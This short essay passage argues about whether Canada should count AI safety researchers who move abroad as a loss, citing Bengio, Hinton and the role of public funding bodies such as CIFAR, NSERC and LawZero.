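Individual researchers may have more influence over AI safety than countries do. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, because of his own standing in the field. Hinton drew worldwide attention when he resigned from Google. On this view, a Canadian who wants AI to be safe should work wherever she can do the most good, even if that is San Francisco, and Canada should not count her departure as a loss.

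Bengio came close to acting on this view in October, when he appealed directly to the labs' employees. But he would not fully accept it, since he asked them to leave and has taken public money to build an alternative.

Individual researchers owe much of their influence to institutions. CIFAR and NSERC supported Hinton when few others would, and a government scholarship let Bengio choose to study neural networks. Today LawZero needs public money to hire staff and rent chips. If a country stopped paying for this kind of support because talented people can work anywhere, it would probably produce fewer people whom the labs had reason to listen to.
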